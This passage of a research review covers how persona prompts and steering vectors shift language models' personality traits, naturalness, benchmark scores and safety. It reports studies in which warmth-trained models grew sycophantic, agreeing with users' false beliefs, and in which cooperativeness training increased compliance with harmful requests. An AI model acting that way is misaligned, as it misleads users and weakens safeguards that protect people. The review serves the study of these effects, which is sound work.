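The plain prompt deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. It gives each trait a score, a label and a short description, for example "20/100 (very low)" for conscientiousness, followed by "spontaneous, flexible, and less structured". Without any training, it comes within about six points of the full method's accuracy and produces slightly more natural text. It also scores higher on both measures than the Big5-Scaler prompt used in the main comparison, though the difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. Some of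 prompting's apparent weakness may therefore come from the choice of prompt. These results come from a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, and larger models follow descriptions much better.

### Less natural text

A naturalness of 2.6 corresponds to an average rating of 1.1 out of 5, so the judges gave the steered Llama dialogues the lowest possible rating almost every time. People gave them about 1.8.

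This is probably close to the worst case for steering, because the researchers added vectors for all five traits at once, throughout the middle half of the model's layers. Hoppe and colleagues had already found that three separately trained directions nearly tripled perplexity. Jin and colleagues, who steered one calibrated trait at a time, kept most replies coherent. The 2.6 is a good reason not to set a whole profile with uncalibrated vectors, but weak evidence against steering a single trait.

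The damage also depends on the trait. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) tested ordinary steering vectors on questions about how to act in a situation. When the vector raised or lowered agreeableness, about 99% of the replies were still valid. For neuroticism, the share was 14% in one direction and 28% in the other. A trait score from such a run describes only the few valid replies, so it means little without the share of replies that were valid.

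The same trade-off can occur in training. When *FATE-5* doubled the weight on profile errors, trait accuracy rose by 3.4 points and naturalness fell by 10.5.

### Traits that nobody requested

Earlier experiments gave mixed evidence on how much changing one trait changes others. Untargeted traits stayed fairly stable under the nine-level prompts. Chittem and colleagues listed the traits that changed most with each requested one, but many of their sixteen traits overlap by definition, so it is unsurprising that introversion moved with reserve and dutifulness with orderliness.

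Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic attempt in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They strengthened each of 24 traits in turn and measured all the others, after removing test questions that gave evidence about more than one trait. They used four methods: system prompts, example replies in the prompt, training on 50 example replies, and reinforcement learning with a judge's score as the reward. They applied these to two 9-billion-parameter Qwen models and a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron.

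In a typical run, the other traits moved on average about 27% as far as the requested one. The figure was between 20% and 31% for every method and model. Larger requested changes produced larger side effects. Some of the 27% must be noise, because the measure ignores direction and counts random fluctuations as movement. Each model also drifted in its own way whatever the target was. Still, an effect of this size matters when a prompt or an adapter is meant to change one trait and leave two dozen others unchanged.

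The direction of the side effects is hard to predict. Training a model to be more cooperative made it more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Correlations between traits in people predicted the side effects of training only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.32), and Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts were about as good. The side effects of the same training on a different model were a much better predictor (0.71), and the effects of prompting the same model for the same trait came between the two (0.58). A developer can therefore use a prompt to preview the effects of training with little compute, but still needs to measure the result.

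Whether side effects are a fault depends on the use. Someone adjusting an assistant wants none, but someone simulating people wants side effects that match the correlations between human traits. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, tested for this match in GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2. They prompted for high and low levels of each of the six HEXACO traits, divided the change in each other trait by the change in the requested one, and compared the ratios with those of 25,914 people.

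Prompting for a low level of one trait moved the other traits in a roughly human pattern. On a measure where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation, the three models scored 0.55 to 0.57. For high levels, they scored −0.29, about zero and −0.11, possibly because they already score high on traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, so asking for more changes the scores only slightly and noise dominates the change. Researchers who build populations from prompts should therefore check both the traits and the correlations between them, especially among the high scorers.

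### Test scores

Fitz and colleagues found that a prompt for extremely low conscientiousness lowered the scores of GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick on safety benchmarks by 20 to 40 points. It also substantially lowered their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. But the prompt describes someone "extremely lazy", "extremely negligent" and "extremely careless". A model that plays this character well should get questions wrong, so the drop is better evidence that the models followed the prompt than that they lost ability.

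WMDP, one of the benchmarks counted as a safety test, measures knowledge that could help someone make weapons, so a lower score on it is arguably an improvement.

Their subtler results matter more to ordinary users, who are unlikely to request a negligent assistant. High extraversion lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 4.6 to 9.4 points and had little effect on MMLU. But telling Llama 4 to be neither agreeable nor disagreeable raised its TruthfulQA score by 9.2 points, so some of the extraversion effect may come from having any personality prompt at all.

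The same problem is much clearer in work on neurons. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, strengthened or suppressed neurons associated with each end of each Big Five trait in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. All ten settings raised accuracy on an instruction-following test by 10.9 to 15.1 points, but all ten lowered accuracy on a set of reasoning problems. The low-extraversion setting reduced average reasoning accuracy from about 62% to about 22%.

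Raising and lowering extraversion both improved instruction-following, so extraversion can't explain both improvements. Most of these shifts must come from interfering with the neurons, regardless of which trait they represent. The difference between the high and low ends of a trait better measures the trait's own effect, and it averaged about 12 points for openness and extraversion and 4 for neuroticism. Chen and colleagues report that 14 of 19 such differences were in the direction that research on people predicts. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least 14 matches about 3% of the time. The effects on reasoning shrank almost to noise in a 14-billion-parameter model, so they may not matter for the much larger models that most people use.

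The situation described in a prompt can also change a model's traits. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120b did better on reasoning tests in situations that raised its openness, and usually did worse in those that raised its neuroticism. They also report that stressful situations such as divorce tended to improve its reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the result for neuroticism. The situations differ in many ways besides their effect on traits, so it is unclear whether the traits caused the differences in reasoning.

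### Warmth and safety

The best-controlled evidence that changing a trait can reduce accuracy comes from a study of warmth. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations, had the replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on them, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o. The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and to 11.9 when the user said they were sad.

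The researchers then trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so the training process alone doesn't explain the warm models' higher error rates. A general loss of capability doesn't explain them either, because the warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU and a mathematics test, except for an 8.6-point fall on MMLU in the smallest model. A developer who checked only those two benchmarks would have missed the problem.

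Asking for warmth in the prompt seems safer than training for it. In the 2025 preprint of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the researchers used system prompts to make two models warmer instead of training them. Accuracy still fell, but by a smaller amount and less consistently than with training. Errors rose by up to 14 points when users stated wrong beliefs.

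A kind persona doesn't make a model fairer. Feng, Fang and Evans tested twelve HEXACO personas on questions that didn't give enough information to answer, where choosing a person instead of "unknown" reveals a stereotype. None of the personas reliably reduced the bias, and some increased it. The persona low in honesty-humility increased it most.

Steering vectors can affect safety even when the trait looks unrelated to it. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examined a technique that adds the vector for an unwanted trait while a model trains on data that would teach that trait, so that training builds less of the trait into the weights. The vectors seemed to overlap with the directions that make a model refuse harmful requests. In most cases the overlap improved safety, but for sycophancy in Llama it did not. Each result comes from a single run, but checking refusals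 after changing a trait takes little work.

Almost all of these experiments compare a strong trait with no trait. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models for up to ten passes through the data and measured warmth along the way, but they tested accuracy only before training and after the second pass. Fitz and colleagues used "extremely" at both ends of the scale. We therefore don't know whether a slightly warmer assistant loses a little accuracy or most of the 7.4 points. Testing the models after their first pass, when they were only partly warm, would be an easy first step.
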